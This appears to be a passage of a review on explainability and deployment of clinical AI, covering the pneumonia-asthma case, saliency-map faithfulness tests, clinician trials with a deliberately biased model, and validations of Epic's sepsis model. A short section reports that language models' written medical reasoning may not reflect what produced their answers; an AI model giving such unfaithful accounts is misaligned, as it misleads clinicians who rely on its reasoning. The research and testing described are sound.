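In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate model consisted of readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

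Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia described a real pattern. Doctors usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

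An accuracy score could not reveal this fault, because researchers test a model on the same kind of records they trained it on. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 25% would die at home. The records show only the 5% death rate, so a model that predicts 5% will look perfectly calibrated. A model that predicts 25%, which is the risk the doctor needs to know, will look badly wrong. External validation at another hospital wouldn't help if doctors there also treated these patients intensively.

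The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had got wrong. They chose logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of the project's patients with a more flexible readable model:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

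Anyone can inspect each f as a graph. The graph for age rises from about −0.25 below age 50 to 0.35 at age 85, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. The full model has 46 graphs for single variables and ten for pairs of variables. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

The graph for asthma again wrongly showed it lowering a patient's predicted risk, and an expert could delete or redraw the graph. Deleting it gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as a similar patient without it, which is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. To redraw it, the expert needs an estimate of asthma's effect from outside the data.

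The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The original project had missed both patterns, even though it had readable models too. Someone who knows enough medicine to be suspicious of such patterns has to read the model, and this becomes harder as models grow. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts readmission to hospital, has more than 4,000 terms, so they suggest showing a doctor only the terms that matter most for each patient.

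### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that an explanation added to an opaque model can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a doctor can't tell whether a given patient is in the other 10%.

Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. In an example from criminal justice, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation could attribute a prediction to race even though the model never used it.

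The last premise is that readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables in a table. Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models. Caruana's results support the premise about accuracy, since the readable model and the best opaque one both had an AUROC of 0.78 on the readmission data.

An explanation can be incomplete and still true, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. "This patient's risk is high mainly because of her age" leaves out most of the calculation but may be correct. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also points out that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. It cites an experiment in which explanations helped users predict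 how a model's output would change when its input did, and an approximate explanation can be enough for that.

Rudin's argument is also weaker for images, where neural networks have a large advantage. Rudin accepts this but believes that developers can make such networks partly interpretable without making them less accurate. If they can't do this for mammograms, for example, a screening programme that used an interpretable system would miss more cancers or raise more false alarms.

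### London's comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argues that proven accuracy can be enough without interpretability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Experience or trials showed that the drugs helped, which was sufficient reason to use them.

Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed it was false. London adds that choosing a less accurate model leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. A hospital may therefore use an opaque system for the specific task on which researchers have validated it, and a general rule in favour of interpretable models would harm patients.

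London therefore draws a different lesson from the asthma case. The model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, but using it to decide who could go without that care would have been a mistake. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describing the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but needing repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

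They still disagree about how a hospital would discover the problem. A careful team could guess that past treatment had distorted the records, but not which patients' records were affected. The pneumonia team found out because one of its models was readable. A prospective trial, which London also recommends, might have exposed the fault, but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home.

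The comparison with drugs is also limited because a model can become less accurate when the patients or scanners change, while a pill has the same chemistry in every hospital. Doctors also trust many drugs because trials measured patient outcomes, and few AI devices have a traceable trial of that kind. London's standard is therefore demanding, and a good score on stored records would not meet it.

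### Ghassemi and colleagues on single decisions

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods for adding explanations to a model fail in various ways, which makes them unreliable guides to decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation instead and caution against requiring explanations.

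Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes one of these failures, the "interpretability gap". A red patch on a lung scan shows which area influenced the model's output, but not what in that area mattered. The clinician has to fill in the reason, and will probably assume that the model responded to whatever the clinician would have noticed there. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, distinguishes explanation from justification, since even a perfect account of how a model reached its answer wouldn't show that the answer was right. Hatherley also warns that some explanations could make a system less useful in the clinic.

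Holm replies that developers can narrow the gap by adding text that names the feature in question. Holm also argues that validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. Suppose an AI system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better than a smaller operation, and the system's good record doesn't answer that question.

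This shows that patients need reasons, but not that current methods can supply them. A heat map wouldn't answer the woman's question either, because she needs to know the likely results of each operation and how they fit her priorities. Ploug and Holm (a different Holm) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

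The case for requiring explanations also depends on how much a system does by itself. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Tests of faithfulness

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple way to find out whether a heat map depends on what a network has learned:

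1. Make a heat map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, then do the same to each earlier layer in turn.
3. Make a new map after each replacement.
4. Compare it with the original, for example by correlating the ranks of the pixels.

By the end, the network knows nothing. If the map has hardly changed, it can't have been showing what the network had learned.

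In a related test, researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the training images and train a second network until it has memorised the shuffled labels. This network will do no better than guessing on new images. If its heat maps look like the original network's, the heat-map method reveals nothing about the link between image and diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran both tests on networks trained on ordinary pictures. Grad-CAM, which is widely used in medicine, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. For some other methods, the map still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were replaced with random ones. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for good explanations.

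Passing such a test shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. In its modified tests, with several objects in each picture, Guided Backpropagation also passed.

Removing the highlighted input is a more direct test. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. The tester blanks out the tenth of the image that the heat map ranks highest and runs the network again. If the probability falls to 35%, but blanking out a random tenth lowers it only to 86%, the highlighted area mattered to the network's prediction. Testers usually repeat this with larger and larger areas and summarise the results as the area under a curve.

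Blanking out part of an image may lower the predicted probability because the network has never seen a blank patch, even if the hidden area wasn't important to the prediction. A variant called "remove and retrain" avoids this problem by training a new network on the altered images and measuring how much accuracy it loses. However, the result describes the new network rather than the one the hospital will use.

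Researchers can also compare heat maps with regions that experts have marked. In the "pointing game", a map scores if its hottest point falls inside the marked region. This test is easy to understand but doesn't really test faithfulness. If a network relies on a label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map will highlight the label instead of the lungs and score badly, while an unfaithful map may score well. A poor match can therefore reflect a problem with the network, the map or both.

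### Results on medical images

Grad-CAM also did well on chest X-rays. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared several methods on images of pneumonia and found that Grad-CAM's maps changed the most when the network's weights or labels were random, and that they were similar for networks of different designs. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) added images of collapsed lungs and checked whether maps stayed the same when researchers trained the same type of network twice, a check that matters because a doctor would have little reason to rely on a map that changed each time.

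Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating several conditions on chest X-rays. Some clinics already use such maps for quality assurance, where they could wrongly reassure staff or lead them to reject a correct result because the map highlighted the wrong place.

Explanations may also be more reliable for some groups than for others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill from video. Its explanations of how surgeons handled the needle were more reliable for operations on smaller prostates (AUPRC 0.54) than on larger ones (0.47).

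Most researchers who provide explanations don't test them. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026) reviewed 78 studies of systems that recognise the standard views in pregnancy scans. They included only studies with explanations or estimates of uncertainty, so explanations are probably less common in the field as a whole.

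| What the researchers did | Studies | Share of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Provided an explanation | 63 | 81% |
| Measured its faithfulness | 22 | 28% |
| Compared it with sonographers' gaze or marked anatomy | 9 | 12% |
| Tested whether it improved clinicians' trust or decisions | 4 | 5% |

### Experiments with clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online experiment. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

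Participants assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps (95% confidence interval) | Change with heat maps (95% confidence interval) |
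|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model led clinicians to make about one extra mistake in every nine judgements. Heat maps reduced this loss of accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they could have prevented more than half of the harm. Even with heat maps, clinicians were still clearly less accurate with the biased model than without any AI.

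The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which should have been easy to interpret as a warning, but many clinicians apparently didn't act on it. Jabbour said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice and ignore the predictions.

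The participants were not radiologists, and they answered an online survey, so they could not examine the patient again as a doctor on a ward could. Specialists may benefit more from heat maps. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's predictions alone. The radiologists with heat maps were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

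Explanations don't always help specialists, though. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with users, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map, equivalent to about seven of 875 readings, was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the scans again.

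The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the model to change its answer, scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and those ratings don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

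### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent medical prose, which most doctors will find easier to follow than a heat map. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, warn that these explanations may not reflect what produced the answers. They cite research outside medicine in which models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would affect their own answers.

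Their rubric scores whether the written argument is accurate, coherent and complete, but a high score doesn't show that the argument is faithful. Jiang and colleagues explain that to test faithfulness, researchers have to change the evidence or the reasoning and observe what happens to the answer.

Suppose a model rules out a blood clot in the lung and gives a normal D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, as its reason. The tester changes the D-dimer result to high and leaves everything else the same. If the model still rules out a clot, the D-dimer result probably wasn't decisive. One such case proves little, because other findings might justify the same answer, so testers need many cases.

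The opposite test adds something that shouldn't matter much, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects a strained muscle. If the model changes its diagnosis to a strained muscle but mentions only the patient's symptoms, its reasoning has left out the note that caused the change.

There seems to be little evidence on how medical language models perform in such tests. Jiang and colleagues report no measurements, their rubric is untested, and none of the general frameworks for judging reasoning that they draw on has been validated on clinical text.

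Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. A doctor can check whether the D-dimer was normal and whether a normal result rules out a clot in this patient, as they would check a colleague's argument. But the doctor can't infer from a sound argument that the model will respond correctly when the next patient's D-dimer is high.

### What to measure it for

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by asking users whether they understand or trust it. This is a poor measure because people may trust an uninformative explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which meaningless explanations produced about as much reported trust as real ones. Better measures depend on the explanation's purpose.

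If explanations are meant to help find faults, researchers can test them on models with known flaws. They could train several models, give half of them a flaw such as the asthma rule or the X-ray label, and ask reviewers to identify the flawed ones with and without explanations. They should also count how often reviewers reject a sound model. The explanations need to be faithful, because an unfaithful one can hide the flaw. Reviewers should look for faults before deployment, when they can compare many cases and consult specialists, because a doctor on a busy ward sees only one heat map at a time.

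If an explanation is meant to help clinicians decide when to trust a system, a study should measure how often they accept the system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. The study needs enough wrong outputs to measure both, because if the system were right in every test case, an explanation that only made clinicians more compliant would look like a success. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by including the biased model.

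Duties to patients need another test, separate from any the law requires. After a consultation, researchers could ask patients what their options were, why the doctor recommended one of them and how uncertain the prediction was. Some of the most helpful information may come from outside the model. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining added explanations with "institutional" ones, which cover who built a system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with the clinicians who use it. Patients can understand these without knowing about neural networks.

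## Fitness for deployment

A system is fit for deployment if it works with the data, staff, workload and oversight of the place that will use it. The same software can be fit for one hospital and unfit for another, so a developer can't establish fitness once for every buyer. Each hospital has to answer five questions:

1. Are the system's inputs available, and good enough, when someone needs the output?
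2. Does it perform well on this hospital's own patients?
3. Can staff handle the number of alerts?
4. Does the output reach someone who can act on it?
5. Who will check the system after it goes live, and how?

### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Google developed an algorithm that grades it from photographs of the eye, and *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) tested the algorithm on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme.

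The algorithm first checks whether a photograph is clear enough to grade. It rejected 3,356 of 29,943 photographs (11%), and the programme's human graders rejected 9%. Specialists reviewed 982 photographs on which the two disagreed and agreed with the algorithm on 71% of them. Of the 603 that only the algorithm had rejected, they judged 547 unusable.

The algorithm's strictness looked like a strength on stored photographs, but it caused problems for patients and nurses in the 11 Thai clinics that Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, partly because many clinics had no room that nurses could darken. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse saw no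 sign of disease, and nurses lost time retaking pictures.

Slow internet connections also delayed the results, because the clinics had to upload each photograph. One nurse said that the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long journey to a hospital.

The algorithm may have been right about most of the photographs it rejected. But a strict standard for image quality helps only if the clinic can take a better picture or the patient can get to a specialist. The test on stored photographs could not show whether either was possible.

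### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the electronic health records company Epic released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own tests, the model had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but identified only 843 of the sepsis cases (33% sensitivity).

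Staff would therefore have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. But most of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis were already getting antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 who were not, or one for every 38 flagged stays. These figures assume that staff assess each patient only once. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who responded to every alert would assess 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis within four hours.

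Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more cases than the two thirds it already misses. It also wouldn't change the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

Different definitions of sepsis better explain the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan team's. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but relies on billing codes, which don't show precisely when sepsis began.

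Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) used the same threshold of 6 in two county emergency departments, where the model raised alerts in 4.9% of visits, compared with Michigan's 18%.

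### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems that had each adjusted it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set a threshold for each one at which the model found 60% of the sepsis cases.

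| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases without a usable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, which flagged 7 to 14 visits for each true case among the same patients. But thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one can't safely copy another's. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the model would find fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

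A higher AUROC didn't always mean fewer false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but more flagged visits per true case than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

The last row of the table concerns missing inputs. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detects 60% of the remaining 70%, it detects only about 42% of all cases. The same software would be more useful at a hospital that takes blood sooner.

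### Counting patients or counting alerts

The number of false alarms depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston, using the new version of the sepsis model without local adjustment.

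In the patient-level analysis, the researchers counted each stay once, using its highest score or, for patients with sepsis, the highest score in the eight hours before onset. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. In the prediction-level analysis, they checked every hour whether each patient developed sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

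Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates a model's performance. It ignores false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. The prediction-level method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

The figure of 0.62 is also lower than in other prediction-level studies. At the four health systems, the AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. Local adjustment may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Their figure therefore excludes any predictive accuracy that comes from sepsis being more common soon after arrival.

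Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The drop may overstate the harm, since the first alert could already have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely. But muting can't make the remaining alerts more accurate. A hospital should test the model with the mute it plans to use.

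### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A model that predicts sepsis can also score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects it. Doctors who suspect sepsis order a lactate test, blood cultures or antibiotics, and these orders appear in the record before the patient meets the formal criteria. A model that relies on these orders will often be right, but its alerts give the doctor no new information.

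Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this problem from data leakage, in which a model uses information recorded after the time of prediction, such as a diagnosis code that staff add at discharge. A lactate order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so a leakage check won't flag it. External validation won't reveal the problem either if doctors at the second hospital order the same tests.

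Administrative data and records of staff activity can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only these data, without test results, vital signs or notes, did almost as well as published models with full records.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, developed a way to check for this shortcut:

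1. Choose recorded events that suggest a doctor suspects sepsis. The researchers used orders for antibiotics, fluids, lactate tests and blood cultures.
2. For each patient, find the earliest of these events.
3. Discard all predictions made after it, or after the patient met the sepsis criteria if that came first.
4. Take the highest remaining score for each stay and recalculate the model's performance.

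They applied this to Epic's first version, using 77,582 stays at Michigan.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged stays per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 6 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 12 to 13 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 20 |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the criteria, so most patients would need a warning before doctors act.

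Some of the drop occurred because less information is available early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model depended on doctors' actions, which is plausible because antibiotics were one of its inputs.

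The second version seems to depend much less on them. In the study of four health systems, its AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when the researchers used the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures as the cut-off. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, the AUROC didn't fall when the cut-off was an order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first lactate order.

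The last comparison is hard to interpret because the AUPRC rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that a larger share of the remaining patients had sepsis, and patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. Yang and colleagues warn that discarding predictions changes the test population, so researchers can't attribute the whole drop to the loss of doctors' clues.

Suspicion can also begin before anyone orders a test. A worried nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure more often, and the model can detect that too. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the check with earlier and later signs of suspicion.

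Patients may not meet the formal definition of sepsis until after doctors would want to treat them. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. They recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the definition used to train many models. At the four health systems, Epic's second version typically gave between 2 and 10 hours' warning before patients met those criteria, so some of its correct alerts may come after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment. However, the survey probably makes early recognition look easier than it is, because doctors on a ward don't receive a summary of the relevant facts.

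Yang and colleagues ask for stronger evidence from developers who claim that a model detects a patient's decline before clinicians do. They propose that reviewers read each record only up to a given time, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the decline was already recognisable. The developer can then compare that time with the times of the model's alert and the doctors' first response. This would be convincing evidence, but it requires many hours of expert reading, and the paper has no data on whether reviewers would agree.

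A model can sometimes reasonably use doctors' actions as inputs. For example, one that helps decide which patients with suspected sepsis need intensive care can use the tests doctors have ordered. But it is risky to use the same model to find sepsis in patients whom nobody suspects of having it, or to move it to a hospital where staff order fewer tests. The model would have less information at such a hospital, which may be among those that most need help.

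### Silent trials

A hospital can run a silent trial to test a model on its own patients before anyone relies on it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals.

The hospital first connects the model to its live data. Staff at Mass General Brigham matched each of the model's inputs to their records and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. The model then scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. Live scoring also tests whether data arrive on time and in the right format.

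At Mass General Brigham, the record system stored the scores for more than five months without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not affect treatment.

The researchers then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Dutta and colleagues did this for 198,494 visits, using three common definitions of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 1.2% to 2.9% of visits, depending on the definition, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They also checked 35 randomly chosen records by hand to confirm that the computer was identifying sepsis correctly.

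Finally, the hospital decides whether to start using the model. It should set the criteria for that decision before seeing the results, for example that the model must find 80% of cases and flag no more patients than staff can assess. Otherwise, people who have spent months installing the software may be tempted to accept whatever it achieves.

The results at Mass General Brigham show why the rule should include workload. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of all visits and identified 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the criteria. That is about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would have sepsis. If each assessment took ten minutes, the alerts would require about 42 hours of staff time a day. As with net benefit under limited capacity, the model's value depends on how many of the flagged patients staff can see.

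The Tufts evaluation also used scores from a silent period, but it covered 11 weeks and used one definition of sepsis and a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When each model found about 60% of cases, staff would have assessed seven flagged patients per true case at Tufts and five at Mass General Brigham. The local training at Mass General Brigham may explain the difference, but the two teams also chose each patient's score differently.

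A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will respond to alerts, whether they will tire of false ones or whether patients will benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of death among patients with sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But the alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

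### Monitoring a model that changes its own results

A model's performance can drift after it goes live because patients, treatments, equipment or record-keeping change. Hospitals can check for drift by recalculating the model's accuracy regularly. Dutta and colleagues did so every week and found none, but their model ran silently, so clinicians did not see its alerts. When clinicians act on alerts, they change the outcomes used to judge the model, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret.

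A useful model can look worse after deployment because doctors act on its alerts and prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 500 patients a month, and 100 of them would meet the sepsis criteria without an alert. If doctors ignore the alerts, the model's positive predictive value is 20%. If they treat patients early and prevent 40 of the 100 from meeting the criteria, it falls to 12%.

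Alerts can also raise the measured positive predictive value without improving the model. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. If alerts prompt these orders for 30 patients whose organs are failing for another reason, the hospital will record them as sepsis cases. Without any early treatment, the positive predictive value would rise to 26%. With both early treatment and these extra orders, it would be 18%, and the hospital would see almost no change.

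Wong and colleagues faced this problem because they tested Epic's second version while clinicians were using it. They found that sepsis was about as common as before, which suggests that the alerts had not greatly changed who counted as a case, although the two effects could have cancelled out. The hospitals were already using the first version's alerts and kept the same procedures, so the new version probably changed doctors' behaviour less than introducing alerts for the first time would have.

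The most reliable solution is to randomly select a comparison group that receives no alerts. The hospital could then measure both the model's accuracy and its effect on patients. But staff may be unwilling to withhold alerts they believe in. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on them for care.

Hospitals can monitor measures such as missing inputs, late scores, the number of alerts and how quickly staff respond without this problem. These can reveal trouble that accuracy measures miss. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which Epic's first version ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well but produced very different numbers of alerts. But a change in these figures doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off. Recalibration doesn't avoid the problem, because it uses the same altered outcomes.

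### Which answers clinicians reject

A deployed language model is even harder to monitor, because most of its answers have no later outcome to compare them with. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) instead used clinicians' reactions to a language model built into the records system of an academic medical centre. Users could click "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" after each answer.

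The researchers trained a second, much simpler model to predict a thumbs down before the language model answered. It used the text of the question, the user's job and department, and which of two language models would respond. They tested it over 19 weeks, adding each week's feedback to its training data before the next week.

The predictor's AUROC was 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), compared with 0.618 for a version that used only the question, so who was asking mattered a great deal. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Physicians complained about false statements and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. Unell and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may often need only a general summary.

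One of the two proposed uses for the predictor is to set a strict threshold and have the system decline questions whose answers users would probably reject. In the test, this threshold flagged 25 questions, and users had rejected the answers to 22 of them. But users rejected 168 answers in total, so declining the flagged questions would have prevented only 13% of the rejections.

With a loose threshold, the system could add a warning or an extra check to flagged answers. This threshold flagged 167 of the 168 answers that users had rejected, but also 248 of the 259 they had accepted, so putting a warning on every answer would give almost the same result. A threshold between these extremes flagged 138 rejected answers and 125 accepted ones, which is more useful, but nearly half the warnings would still be unnecessary.

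Users gave feedback on only 1.6% of 74,729 interactions, and those who did may have had unusually strong opinions. The 39% rejection rate in the test therefore doesn't mean that clinicians disliked 39% of all answers.

Clinicians may also reject a correct answer because it is too long, or accept a false one because it sounds right. If nurse practitioners reject fewer answers because they check them less closely, a predictor that uses job titles would give them fewer warnings even though they need more. Clinicians' reactions can show whether a system suits its users, but a hospital still has to check a sample of accepted answers against the records.

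### Measuring deployability

Some researchers want to make fitness for deployment something hospitals can measure and compare. *Clinical Deployability* (Cabitza and Dragoni, 2026) defines it as readiness for real clinical work and divides it into three areas. The first is whether people can use the system safely for the task. The second is whether the system can become and remain part of the clinic's routine. The third is accountability, which includes how well decisions turn out in use and whether the organisation can control the risks.

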